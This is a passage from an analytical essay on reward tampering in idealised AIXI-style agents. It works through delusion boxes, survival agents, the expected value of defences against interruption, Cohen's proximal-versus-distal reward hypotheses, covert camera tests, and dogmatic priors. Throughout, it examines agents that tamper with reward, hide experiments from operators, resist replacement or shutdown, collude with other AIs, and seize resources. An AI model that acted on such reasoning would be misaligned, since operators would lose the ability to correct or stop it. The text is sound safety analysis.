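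A real learner would have to estimate both numbers from its prior, and the prior could be wrong about what there is to discover. Ring and Orseau wrote that they expected the learner to behave similarly, then treated it in their discussion as the only learning agent that avoids constant use of the box. Later that year, Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that, for a class of horizons, a learning version eventually does as well as an agent that knows its environment.

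That proof covers deterministic worlds. In the interview, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said "one could well consider" self-delusion. Similarly, an agent that values surprise could watch a fair coin being tossed forever, because each toss is unpredictable, even though it learns nothing from another toss once it knows the coin is fair. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which value surprise, from information-seeking agents, which value learning. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, notes that a rich enough source of noise can trap the entropy-seeking kind.

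The box could itself be a source of random observations. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that the argument for the knowledge-seeking agent relies on the box being unable to generate them. If the box contains a random number generator, an entropy-seeking agent may have a reason to use the box after all.

Orseau et al. repaired the design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent, KL-KSA, values the information it expects to gain about which world it is in, and they showed that it does not count noise as information. An agent that resists self-delusion can still do harm, though. Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents still have the usual reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources.

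### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is sound given its assumptions. The easiest one to miss is in a footnote, where Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as it must be for the argument to work.

The agent might not need much exploration. Suppose it starts with $P=0.01$ and that, without a box, a reward of 1 would arrive by chance on one step in ten. Each time the agent sends the program and receives a 1, the odds in favour of the box grow tenfold. After three successes $P$ is about 0.91, and after four about 0.99.

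But the agent has to run those tests, and like the toy agent that never tried R, it may never do so. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, which the footnote cites for its method, extended the proof that AIXI can behave suboptimally so that it covers any fixed prior. Ring and Orseau's result describes what a reward maximizer does once it believes the box exists, but leaves open whether AIXI would come to believe that.

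Sending the box a program also takes no time or energy, and the agent can still choose any action in the inner environment. Real tampering usually requires some sacrifice, and then the length of the agent's horizon matters again.

The inner environment has no access to the program. Ring and Orseau say they assumed this for simplicity and to emphasize how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. So no operator can catch the agent tampering and shut it down, and that threat was what kept the agent with the camera at work. Everitt and Hutter make the tampering part of the world's state, where someone could in principle notice it, but their agent acts only once, so it never faces the consequences.

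### Tampering without seizure

Once the agent is certain that the box will give it a reward of 1 at every future step, all actions in the inner environment are equally good. Ring and Orseau specify that their agents break ties lexicographically, so the agent would keep repeating the first action in the ordering. Its utility function would not favour gathering resources or disabling its operators over standing still.

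While the agent is still unsure whether the box exists, it has a reason to keep working. It can send the program and do the task at the same time, so that it still earns reward from the task if there is no box.

The agent has no reason to defend itself because nothing can interrupt it. The inner environment cannot remove the box or lower a reward that the box overwrites, and nobody can switch the agent off. Ring and Orseau call these agents "immortal" and say that they have nothing to lose by using the box. In the next part of their paper, they drop the assumption of immortality and let the environment rewrite the agent's code.

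## From altering reward to guarding it

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. Even an agent with a perfect reward signal could therefore lose its program.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

At each step the agent now outputs a program for the box, an action for the inner environment, and the code it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. Because an external, infinitely fast computer executes this code, nobody can cut the power or smash the processor, and the only way to stop the agent is to overwrite its code.

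Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 on each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two agents behave identically under three conditions. The agent must already know its environment and plan optimally in it. The only programs that can ever run must be the original agent and a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output zeros. The inner environment's true output, including the true reward, must still reach the agent alongside the falsified reward.

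While the original code runs, the agent sets the box to print a reward of 1 and receives 1. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets full reward on exactly the steps when its code is intact, so a plan that maximizes total reward also maximizes the number of those steps. The task no longer affects the agent's choices, except where doing it helps the agent survive.

This conclusion depends largely on allowing only two programs. Suppose the operators would instead replace the tampering agent with an honest worker that earns 0.6 per step. The original agent's planning formula would still count rewards earned after the replacement. If the agent had a 0.3 chance of winning a fight with the operators, and would get nothing after a defeat, it would do better to accept the replacement. The survival agent gets no utility from the honest worker's rewards and would fight at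 any odds. If the new program left the box printing 1s, the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to resist.

Ring and Orseau call the circumstances they assume "reasonable" and expect a learning agent to eventually behave in the same way, but do not prove this. A weaker conclusion holds much more widely, namely that an agent has a reason to protect its code if losing it would reduce its reward.

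The condition about true observations matters because an agent has to see a threat to avoid it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents fake the observations they would need to defend themselves. The goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe state first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it gets utility from learning, not from survival alone.

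An agent that maximizes its survival does not necessarily attack anyone. If the operators overwrite any agent that stops working, and the agent cannot prevent this, the optimal survival agent does its work. A survival agent that is still learning may also be too cautious to attack. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the agent's program for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, even if the danger has gone away.

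### What a lower risk is worth

How hard an agent works to prevent an interruption depends on how much reward the interruption would cost. Suppose a tampering agent gets a reward of 1 per step until something ends the rewards for good, and that this happens with probability $p$ after each step. Over $m$ steps, the agent expects a total of

$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\cdots+(1-p)^{m-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{p}.$$

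Now suppose the agent can build a defence, perhaps a backup generator and a locked door, that cuts the risk per step from one in a million to one in ten million.

| Steps the agent counts | Expected reward at $p=10^{-6}$ | Expected reward at $p=10^{-7}$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9950 | 99.9995 | 0.0045 |
| 10,000 | 9,950 | 9,995 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,121 | 951,626 | 319,505 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,999,546 | 8,999,546 |

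Over short horizons, the gain from a defence is roughly half the reduction in risk times the square of the number of steps. A horizon ten times longer therefore makes the same defence a hundred times as valuable, because there are more chances for an interruption and more reward to lose from each one.

If building the defence takes one step without reward, the agent needs a horizon of about 1,500 steps for it to be worthwhile. If building it takes 1,000 steps without reward, the agent needs a horizon of about 49,000. An agent with a horizon of a million steps would give up reward for almost 200,000 of them to get the same protection.

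Discounting works similarly. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected total is $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, so a constant risk $p$ has the same effect as a little extra discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$ the defence raises the total from 99.990 to 99.999, which is hardly worth the effort. At $\gamma=0.999999$ it raises the total from 500,000 to about 909,000.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen agrees that his argument that agents would seize control of their reward depends on fairly long horizons, and would not apply to an agent built to maximize only its next few rewards. He thinks maximizing the average reward instead of the total would change little.

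### Why a full reward does not satisfy the agent

Rewards are usually capped at 1 per step, but AIXI maximizes the total, so an agent that has secured a reward of 1 still gains by protecting it. Over a million steps the total could reach 1,000,000, but an agent with a $10^{-6}$ risk per step of permanently losing its reward expects only 632,121. Cutting that risk by a factor of ten adds 319,505, and the next two tenfold cuts add about 43,400 and 4,500. The gains shrink quickly, but they reach zero only when the risk does.

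Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes close to ideal, particularly wants the kind of power that protects it against the few terrible ones. An agent that has successfully tampered with its reward fits this description well, because nearly every future in which the reward signal stays on is as good as any other, and the main remaining risk is losing the signal.

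A different kind of limit is a ceiling on utility, which AIXI's action rule lacks. Suppose an agent's utility rose with total reward up to 1,000 and then stayed flat. Once the agent had received 1,000 units of reward, nothing that happened afterwards could change its utility, so it would guard its signal only until then.

A related objection is that tampering is easier than conquest. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". A forum essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, argues seriously that an AI clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of its goal could more easily bribe someone to change its source code, or fire gamma rays at its own memory to max out a counter. On this view, misaligned AI would most likely wirehead without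 causing a catastrophe.

Unlike the joke, AIXI's formula does not count effort against a plan. A harder plan is worse for AIXI only if it brings less expected reward, and hacking the signal and then defending it can bring more than hacking it alone. A host of Hear This Idea raised a similar objection with Cohen, saying that changing a line of code must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that an agent which only changed the code would expect people to shut it down the next day. This holds only if people would notice the change and could still act. Otherwise, the easy hack would be enough to protect the agent's reward from people.

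### From some defences to all resources

The argument so far doesn't show that the agent would take everything. It could guard its reward with a backup generator and a locked door, which would leave plenty of energy for everyone else. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for the more extreme outcome, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. To show that an agent would do this, the argument needs a further premise about what additional resources can do.

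The argument rests on Cohen's claim that an agent can always use more energy to fortify its sensors. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats. It also assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a direct contest. It concludes that people would have no energy left to live on.

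In the interview, Cohen says the agent would build a defence against comets if it raised the chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. These figures describe the whole period, so the improvement is far smaller than the one in the table. The defence adds less than a millionth of the total reward, or about 0.9 of a single step's reward if the agent counts a million steps. An agent that still had to work for its reward might well not build it.

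A successful tamperer, however, gets a reward of 1 per step whether it builds telescopes or stands still, so it loses no reward by spending time and energy. Cohen remarks that people feel spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. A designer could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but the agent now controls the signal that would carry the penalty.

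But acquiring the resources is also dangerous, and that danger can outweigh the added safety. Suppose an agent with a horizon of a million steps has already reduced its risk of destruction to one in a billion per step. Its expected total reward is 999,500 out of a possible million, so perfect safety could add only 500. If seizing the power grid carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the agent destroyed at the start, the attempt would reduce its expected reward by about 1,000, and the agent would leave the grid alone. With a horizon of a billion steps, the same agent's expected reward would be only about 632 million out of a possible billion, so it would accept up to a 37% chance of destruction in exchange for perfect safety.

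Cohen similarly says that once things are going extremely well for the agent, doing something unprecedented, such as taking its own computer apart, becomes less attractive because it might go wrong. The same risk counts against starting a war, unless the agent is confident of winning or considers people a greater danger than the war.

General arguments about power are also weaker for resources than for survival. Tarsney models an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one left, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing and usually has others to choose from, so survival is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney calls the corresponding argument for resources "more tenuous", because it assumes that things like money and energy help with every possible goal. A tamperer's goal is known,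 so the argument only has to cover that goal, but we would still need to show that each extra unit of energy makes the tamperer's reward signal safer.

Another proposal, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), avoids the question of energy. The paper studies Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, and reinterprets one term in its mathematics as a bonus for empowerment, meaning control over future states and options. It argues that such an agent gains power even when power brings no immediate advantage in reward. This would make the case that the agent seeks resources much easier to make, but AIXI's own action rule adds up only rewards, so AIXI values control only for the reward it expects control to bring.

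Cohen doubts that other AI systems would check an agent that tries to take everything, because machines that also maximize reward could accept an offer of maximal reward for all of them. Two equally strong agents could share a defence against comets and leave humans out. The hosts suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen thought this would be unstable, since any small advantage, such as winning a human's trust, could decide the contest. His argument depends on the AI systems acting as a check being able to tamper with their reward and planning far enough ahead to have a reason to do so.

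### How death enters the mathematics

The calculations above treat an interruption as the end of all reward. The nearest thing to such an event in AIXI's own mathematics is semimeasure loss, which for a hypothesis $\nu$ at a given step is

$$L_\nu=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid\text{history},\text{action}).$$

Martin and colleagues prove that the agent values this loss like an endless reward of zero by constructing a second environment that assigns the missing probability to a "death percept". This percept has a reward of 0 and, once it appears, repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The probabilities now add up to 1, and every policy has the same value as before, because all the new terms contain a reward of zero. An agent can therefore account for death in its plans without explicitly representing it.

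Wyeth and Hutter give a small example, which they call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The weight of a reward halves at each step, starting from one half. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1.$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of $2^{-t}$ of still receiving percepts at step $t$, so its value is

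$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

The safe action is better even though the risky one pays twice as much.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards would make no difference in most reinforcement learning, because every policy would lose the same amount. Here, the subtraction leaves the safe policy with $-2$ at every step and a value of $-2$, while the risky one gets $-1$ until the agent dies and has a value of $-\tfrac13$. The agent now prefers the action that may kill it, because death is still worth 0, the best available outcome. Martin and colleagues proved this reversal for negative rewards.

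They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became able to, before improving itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

Tampering complicates this idea. If rewards run from $-1$ to 0, an agent that fully controls its signal gets 0 per step, the same as it would get by dying. It therefore has no reason to avoid destruction, but it still has a reason to stop anyone from repairing the signal, because the agent would then go back to working at $-0.4$ per step.

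These results depend on reading semimeasure loss as death, which Wyeth and Hutter question. A program that gets stuck in an endless calculation and prints nothing more may just be a predictor that has stopped making predictions, rather than a description of a world in which someone unplugs the agent. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

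In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation after the percepts stop is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy is then worth $\tfrac43$ instead of $\tfrac23$, and the agent prefers it to the safe one. When the lowest possible reward is 0, as it usually is for AIXI, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 at every step, and both readings give the same values. But the cautious rule is optional. An agent that rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would ignore semimeasure loss, so the loss would give it no reason to defend itself.

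Even on the death reading, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls as it survives. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 1% chance of death per step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 steps its probability has fallen from 50% to about 27%, and after 1,000 steps to about 1 in 23,000, even if the true risk is still 1%. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death eventually goes to zero along the path it actually follows.

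The estimate does not have to fall for actions the agent avoids. If it never jumps off a cliff, it may keep believing that the jump would kill it. A long-lived AIXI might therefore lose interest in defending itself against comets, because it has survived every day so far, but still fear what its operators would do if it attacked them. Whether it can properly model its own destruction is a separate problem. AIXI can, however, learn from interruptions it survives. If the operators take back the reward button for an hour and its reward drops, the drop becomes part of its history, and it can learn to prevent the next one.

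## Which source of reward the universal prior favours

AIXI will plan to tamper with its reward only if it gives enough weight to hypotheses on which tampering works. Ring and Orseau did not address whether it would, because their calculation starts after the agent has learned about the delusion box. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues argued that an advanced agent would conclude that its reward comes from the physical signal rather than from whatever its designers wanted the signal to report.

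For AIXI, this is partly a question about program length. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the agent starts out uncertain about both its reward function and the rest of its world, and it weighs the candidates for both by simplicity. Its designers can't settle the matter by typing "make the world better" into the computer, because AIXI's action rule has no place for such a sentence. The agent could read it as an observation, but the words would affect its choices only as evidence about future rewards.

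### The box and the camera

The distal hypothesis is that reward tracks the state of the world the designers care about, while the proximal hypothesis is that it tracks the physical signal that reaches the agent. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains the difference with an example that assumes away the hard problem of judging how well things are going. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

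On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these are the same number, and both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has ever received. (Cohen borrowed the terms from a problem in philosophy, which is roughly why a thought about a tree is about the tree and not about the image on the retina.)

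*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* defines what it means for a hypothesis to model a feature of the real world. For every possible sequence of actions, the rewards the hypothesis predicts must have the same probability distribution as the feature would have. Maximizing reward within the hypothesis is then the same as maximizing that feature in reality. The number on the box and the number in the camera are different features because some sequences of actions make them differ. If the agent has never taken such actions, its history cannot show which of the two it is being rewarded for.

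*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) notes that AIXI's hypotheses include one on which reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. It says this hypothesis will "likely come to dominate" AIXI's beliefs because it is true. But a hypothesis doesn't come to dominate just by being true, because Bayesian updating changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to a percept. If the operator always presses the key that matches how well the task went, the relative weight of "reward follows the key" and "reward follows the task" never changes. Evidence can favour one over the other only if their predictions differ, for example when the operator presses the wrong key by mistake or in an experiment.

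### Six assumptions

Cohen's argument that the agent would run the experiment, and then seize its reward, rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It does not start out considering the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
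4. Experiments that could separate the two hypotheses cost little.
5. The agent has a rich enough choice of actions that some sequence of them would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

Cohen defends the assumption about forming hypotheses with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early on what earns points in each game, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. He is more careful about rational planning. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan this way, but he has designed one that does not. (The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, for example, assumes the worst within reason about each plan, which discourages experiments.)

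AIXI by definition forms hypotheses and plans as the argument requires. The assumptions about taking over the world and beating opponents concern its situation, and they matter only once it aims to secure the reward signal. The remaining assumptions concern the initial plausibility of the proximal hypothesis and how much reward AIXI would lose by testing it. These two factors can compensate for each other, since a test that loses little enough reward can be worthwhile even if AIXI treats the proximal hypothesis as probably false.

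### The paper test

Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The program that reads the digits uses only the camera's image, so the agent receives 1. This rules out any deterministic program that predicted 0.4.

The test could not have refuted the proximal hypothesis. That would require the reward to stay at 0.4 while the camera saw a 1, but the number on the box can reach the agent only through the camera. The operators might notice the paper and send a reward of 0 as a punishment. That 0 would also arrive through some physical channel, so the agent would learn more about which channel determines its reward but would get no evidence favouring the box.

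Cohen and colleagues write that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The paper test does distinguish between two particular hypotheses, but the agent can never get evidence that favours the box over the signal.

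Even so, the refutation is not final for AIXI, because AIXI considers every program, including one that sets reward equal to the number on the box except at step 400,000, when the agent held up the paper. Specifying one step in a million takes about 20 bits, so this patched program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simple distal one. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer than the simple distal program, it now leads the patched program by 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. If it is 30 bits longer, the patched program is still 10 bits ahead and the agent needs another test. Each further test requires another exception, which adds roughly 20 bits, so a few tests are usually enough.

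The agent may not need to run the test. Digit-reading software sometimes mistakes a 3 for an 8, lenses get dirty, and people press the wrong key, so the reward sometimes differs from the number on the box. A distal program can account for these mistakes only by listing them as exceptions or treating them as noise, whereas a program that models the dirty lens can predict them. Cohen's example assumes that no such mistake has happened yet. That assumption is unlikely to hold over a long life, and dropping it makes his conclusion more likely.

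### What each hypothesis costs in bits

To compare the two hypotheses before any test, it helps to split each program into two parts. One part simulates the world and takes $W$ bits. The other is a pointer, which specifies where in the simulation to read off the reward. (The shortest programs need not divide this neatly.) If the distal pointer takes $d$ bits and the proximal pointer takes $p$ bits, the ratio of their weights is

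$$\frac{w_{\text{proximal}}}{w_{\text{distal}}}=\frac{2^{-(W+p)}}{2^{-(W+d)}}=2^{\,d-p}.$$

A simulation of the whole Earth may take an enormous number of bits, but both hypotheses include it, so the size of the world model cancels out. The hypotheses then differ in length only by the handicap $b=p-d$, the number of extra bits in the proximal pointer.

Cohen thinks the handicap is small for an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and the infrastructure around them. An agent that already models all that needs little more to represent the idea that its reward comes from the camera. Another reason is that AIXI's definition requires each hypothesis to print the agent's observations as well as its rewards. If the camera's image is one of those observations, every surviving program already computes it. The proximal program can read the number from the image, while the distal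 program also has to specify where the box is. The handicap could then be zero or even negative.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that a universal prior favours worlds containing similar agents, because a program can describe similar agents more briefly together than separately. A hypothesis that uses one camera for both images and rewards saves bits in much the same way, though the paper doesn't discuss where reward comes from.

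Cohen's example of a large handicap for the proximal hypothesis is an agent that sees only a chessboard and gets a reward when it wins. A distal program needs the rules, an opponent and a pointer to the result. A proximal program needs a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game and evaluates the result. The world models do not cancel, because only the proximal hypothesis needs the planet. Cohen expects a rational agent to take the distal hypothesis for granted and spend no time testing it. Testing would also be difficult for an agent that can only move pieces, since it would have to find a pattern of pawn moves that sends a message to the people watching.

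This handicap can shrink if the agent's observations contain evidence about the outside world. Suppose the program that simulates the planet is 10,000 bits longer, but predicts a human opponent's moves slightly better because it models fatigue and bedtimes. If it gains an average of 0.01 bits per move, it catches up after a million moves. An agent that plays against a copy of itself on a sealed computer gets almost no such evidence, while an agent that reads people's email gets a lot.

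In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say the agent should take both possibilities seriously unless it has "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. In AIXI, such a conviction would have to be a large difference in program length.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step from its task and would earn 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees, if the proximal hypothesis is true. If only the two hypotheses remain, the proximal one has a probability of $1/(1+2^b)$. Compared with doing the task throughout, a conclusive test with $m$ steps left is worth about

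$$\frac{0.5\,m}{1+2^b}$$

before subtracting its cost.

| Handicap in bits | 1,000 steps left | 1,000,000 steps left | 1,000,000,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250,000 | 250,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 488 | 487,805 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 477 |
| 30 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 | 0.47 |

If holding up the paper means losing one step of work, worth 0.5 units of reward, an agent with a million steps left runs the test when the handicap is 10 bits but narrowly declines when it is 20. At 10 bits, it would be willing to spend more than 900 steps preparing the experiment.

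Each extra bit roughly halves the value of the test, and doubling the horizon restores it, so a horizon a thousand times longer makes up for only about 10 bits. The chess agent is so different from the one with the camera because, to overcome a handicap of 10,000 bits, it would need a horizon whose length in steps is a number with about 3,000 digits. At the other extreme, Cohen gives a case where one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares about only five more rewards. The test is then worth at most a few billionths of a unit.

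The calculation changes if a test could get the agent shut down. With a million steps left, permanent shutdown would lose it 500,000 units of reward from the task. It can accept a shutdown risk of about one in a thousand at a handicap of 10 bits, and about one in a million at 20 bits. As in the earlier shutdown examples, a longer horizon doesn't help. So the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward also requires that they go unnoticed or unpunished. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually come up with an experiment that sacrifices little reward. Putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera would itself sacrifice little, but the operators may be watching and shut the agent down.

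### How much depends on the choice of machine

All these handicaps depend on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but in the table, a change of 10 bits is enough to make a worthwhile experiment not worth running. Like the toy agent that never tried R, an agent that declines the experiment may never get the evidence that would correct its prior.

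Leike and Hutter showed how bad this can get. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow any computable policy its designer chooses. Let $\pi$ be the policy of doing the assigned task and leaving the camera alone, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. The construction adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

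$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This still counts as a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

While the agent obeys, the threatening environment $\nu$ and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so their weights stay in the same proportion. Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ and measure value as average reward per step. Then $\nu$ has about 99% of the total weight and $\xi$ about 1%. If the agent covers the camera, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 per step in $\xi$, so its expected value is less than 0.01. Doing the task gives 0.5, so the agent keeps working, even if every ordinary hypothesis predicts that covering the camera would give it maximum reward forever.

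A small change is enough to cause this. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine with this prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. If the agent stood to lose only a step of work, a 7-bit handicap would hardly deter it from the paper test. Here the threatened loss is all future reward, which grows with the horizon.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to mixtures that are not among the agent's hypotheses. It pairs each environment with a version that punishes disobedience and gives the punishing version much more weight. The agent disobeys only when it expects the prescribed policy to earn very little reward, because it then has little to lose. In the example, this happens only if the expected average reward from the task falls to about 0.01 or less.

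As a safety measure, the dogmatic prior has two drawbacks. First, the designer has to write down the whole policy $\pi$, and someone who can do that has little need for AIXI. A prior that punished only tampering would need a definition of tampering in terms of actions and percepts, which is a large part of the original problem. Second, the prior can make an agent incompetent. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI is supposed to predict a sequence of bits but sticks to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than flipping a coin.

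The theorem also covers the opposite case, where the policy $\pi$ is to cover the camera immediately. A suitable prior would make AIXI follow that policy as long as it expected more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. So whether AIXI tampers with its reward depends on which universal prior it uses. Hutter's 2012 description of the model as "essentially uniquely defined" now looks too strong, at least as a claim about its behaviour.

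Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine, which makes it hard to exclude these machines on the grounds that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural and describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can translate to and from some reference machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

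It seems reasonable to set aside machines with a built-in threat against covering cameras, but this is a judgement about which priors are sensible, and the definition of AIXI doesn't rule those machines out. Without such a threat, the result depends on the handicap and on the real risks of testing, as in the table.

Adding extra exploration to AIXI would also weaken the effect of a bad prior. Leike and Hutter mention an agent, BayesExp, that explores enough to approach optimal behaviour on average over time, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. This requires it to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Presumably it would also try holding things up in front of its camera. Such exploration can lead an agent to abandon useful prior beliefs as well as arbitrary ones.

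### Teaching the difference

A host of Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent which hypothesis its designers mean. During training, the designers could put paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that the resulting number is not its real reward.

Cohen replied that the designers need some way to tell the agent that a reward is wrong, such as pressing a button. The agent can then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, in which case reward is 0 or whatever else fits the training data. This hypothesis is slightly longer than the one without the button, but it fits the corrections as well as the distal hypothesis does. It also gives the agent a reason to control both the button and the camera.

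Cohen left open whether designers could repeat this trick until the proximal hypothesis became too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate it. The table suggests they would need a handicap of at least 20 bits for an agent with a million steps left and a test that takes one step of work. But more lessons of the same kind add almost nothing, because a single clause about the button covers them all. Each lesson would have to make the proximal hypothesis longer without lengthening the distal one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* instead changes the prior, by penalizing programs that use a lot of memory.

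The other host proposed making the wires tamper-proof and shielding the equipment. Cohen answered that tampering is already very hard in his model, since the agent would have to take over the world to get away with it. Better shielding makes testing and tampering harder, but it doesn't make the distal hypothesis more probable.

### Sources even closer than the camera

After the program reads the number from the camera, the number travels down a wire and the computer stores it in memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward is what the operator enters or what a particular memory cell contains. Both hypotheses can predict the agent's experience accurately as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. The paper concludes that a reassuring diagram of what the agent can really influence is not enough to predict how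 it will behave, because the agent plans with its own hypotheses.

The agent can run a version of the paper test at each of these points. If it changes the signal in the wire while the camera still sees a 0.4, it can refute the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees. It could then do the same with the memory cell. One might expect it to continue inwards until it was rewriting its own code.

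Cohen expects the agent to stop before breaking into its own computer, because doing so is risky and it has little left to gain. Suppose it controls the camera and expects to lose only one unit of reward over the next million steps. Switching to the wire could then gain it at most one unit. If it gives the wire hypothesis a probability of 0.5, the test is worth at most half a unit. Wrecking the computer would lose it about a million units, so a risk of more than about one in two million is enough to deter it. The agent can therefore stop while still unsure exactly where its reward comes from.

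Which source of reward the agent favours makes little difference to the people around it. The camera, the wire and the memory cell are all parts of a system that someone could switch off, so an agent that controls any of them has a similar reason to protect the rest of the system.

The source can also be ordinary. Cohen imagines a chatbot whose users sometimes tell it "perfect, that's great". The chatbot never considers that its reward might depend on anything except hearing such words, but it could still interfere with what its microphone picks up. He argues that an agent that has to learn new goals as it goes along must get information about them from observations, which always have a physical source.

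### An agent that never doubts the distal hypothesis

One of the hosts wondered whether the difference between the hypotheses matters much, since even an agent with the right idea about its reward might seize power to prevent interruptions. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might seek power. With the magic box, though, it would use that power to make the world better, because the number on the box is assumed to measure how good the world is. If the reward instead came from a person reporting their satisfaction, the agent might hold back, since the person might not be satisfied with a takeover. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis cares about people's wishes only when they affect the signal, so it can ignore them once it controls the signal.

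Cohen thinks that describing the chess agent's beliefs about reward is equivalent to saying that it simply wants to win at chess, though some people would find talk of beliefs confusing. He prefers to talk about beliefs because doing so shows how strong a bias the agent needs in favour of the distal hypothesis. In chess, the simplicity prior provides that bias because the rules of the game are much shorter than a description of the Earth. The prior probably doesn't provide it in the case of the box and the camera, and experience can't make up for this because evidence on this question can only count against the distal hypothesis.

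## Replacing reward with a utility function

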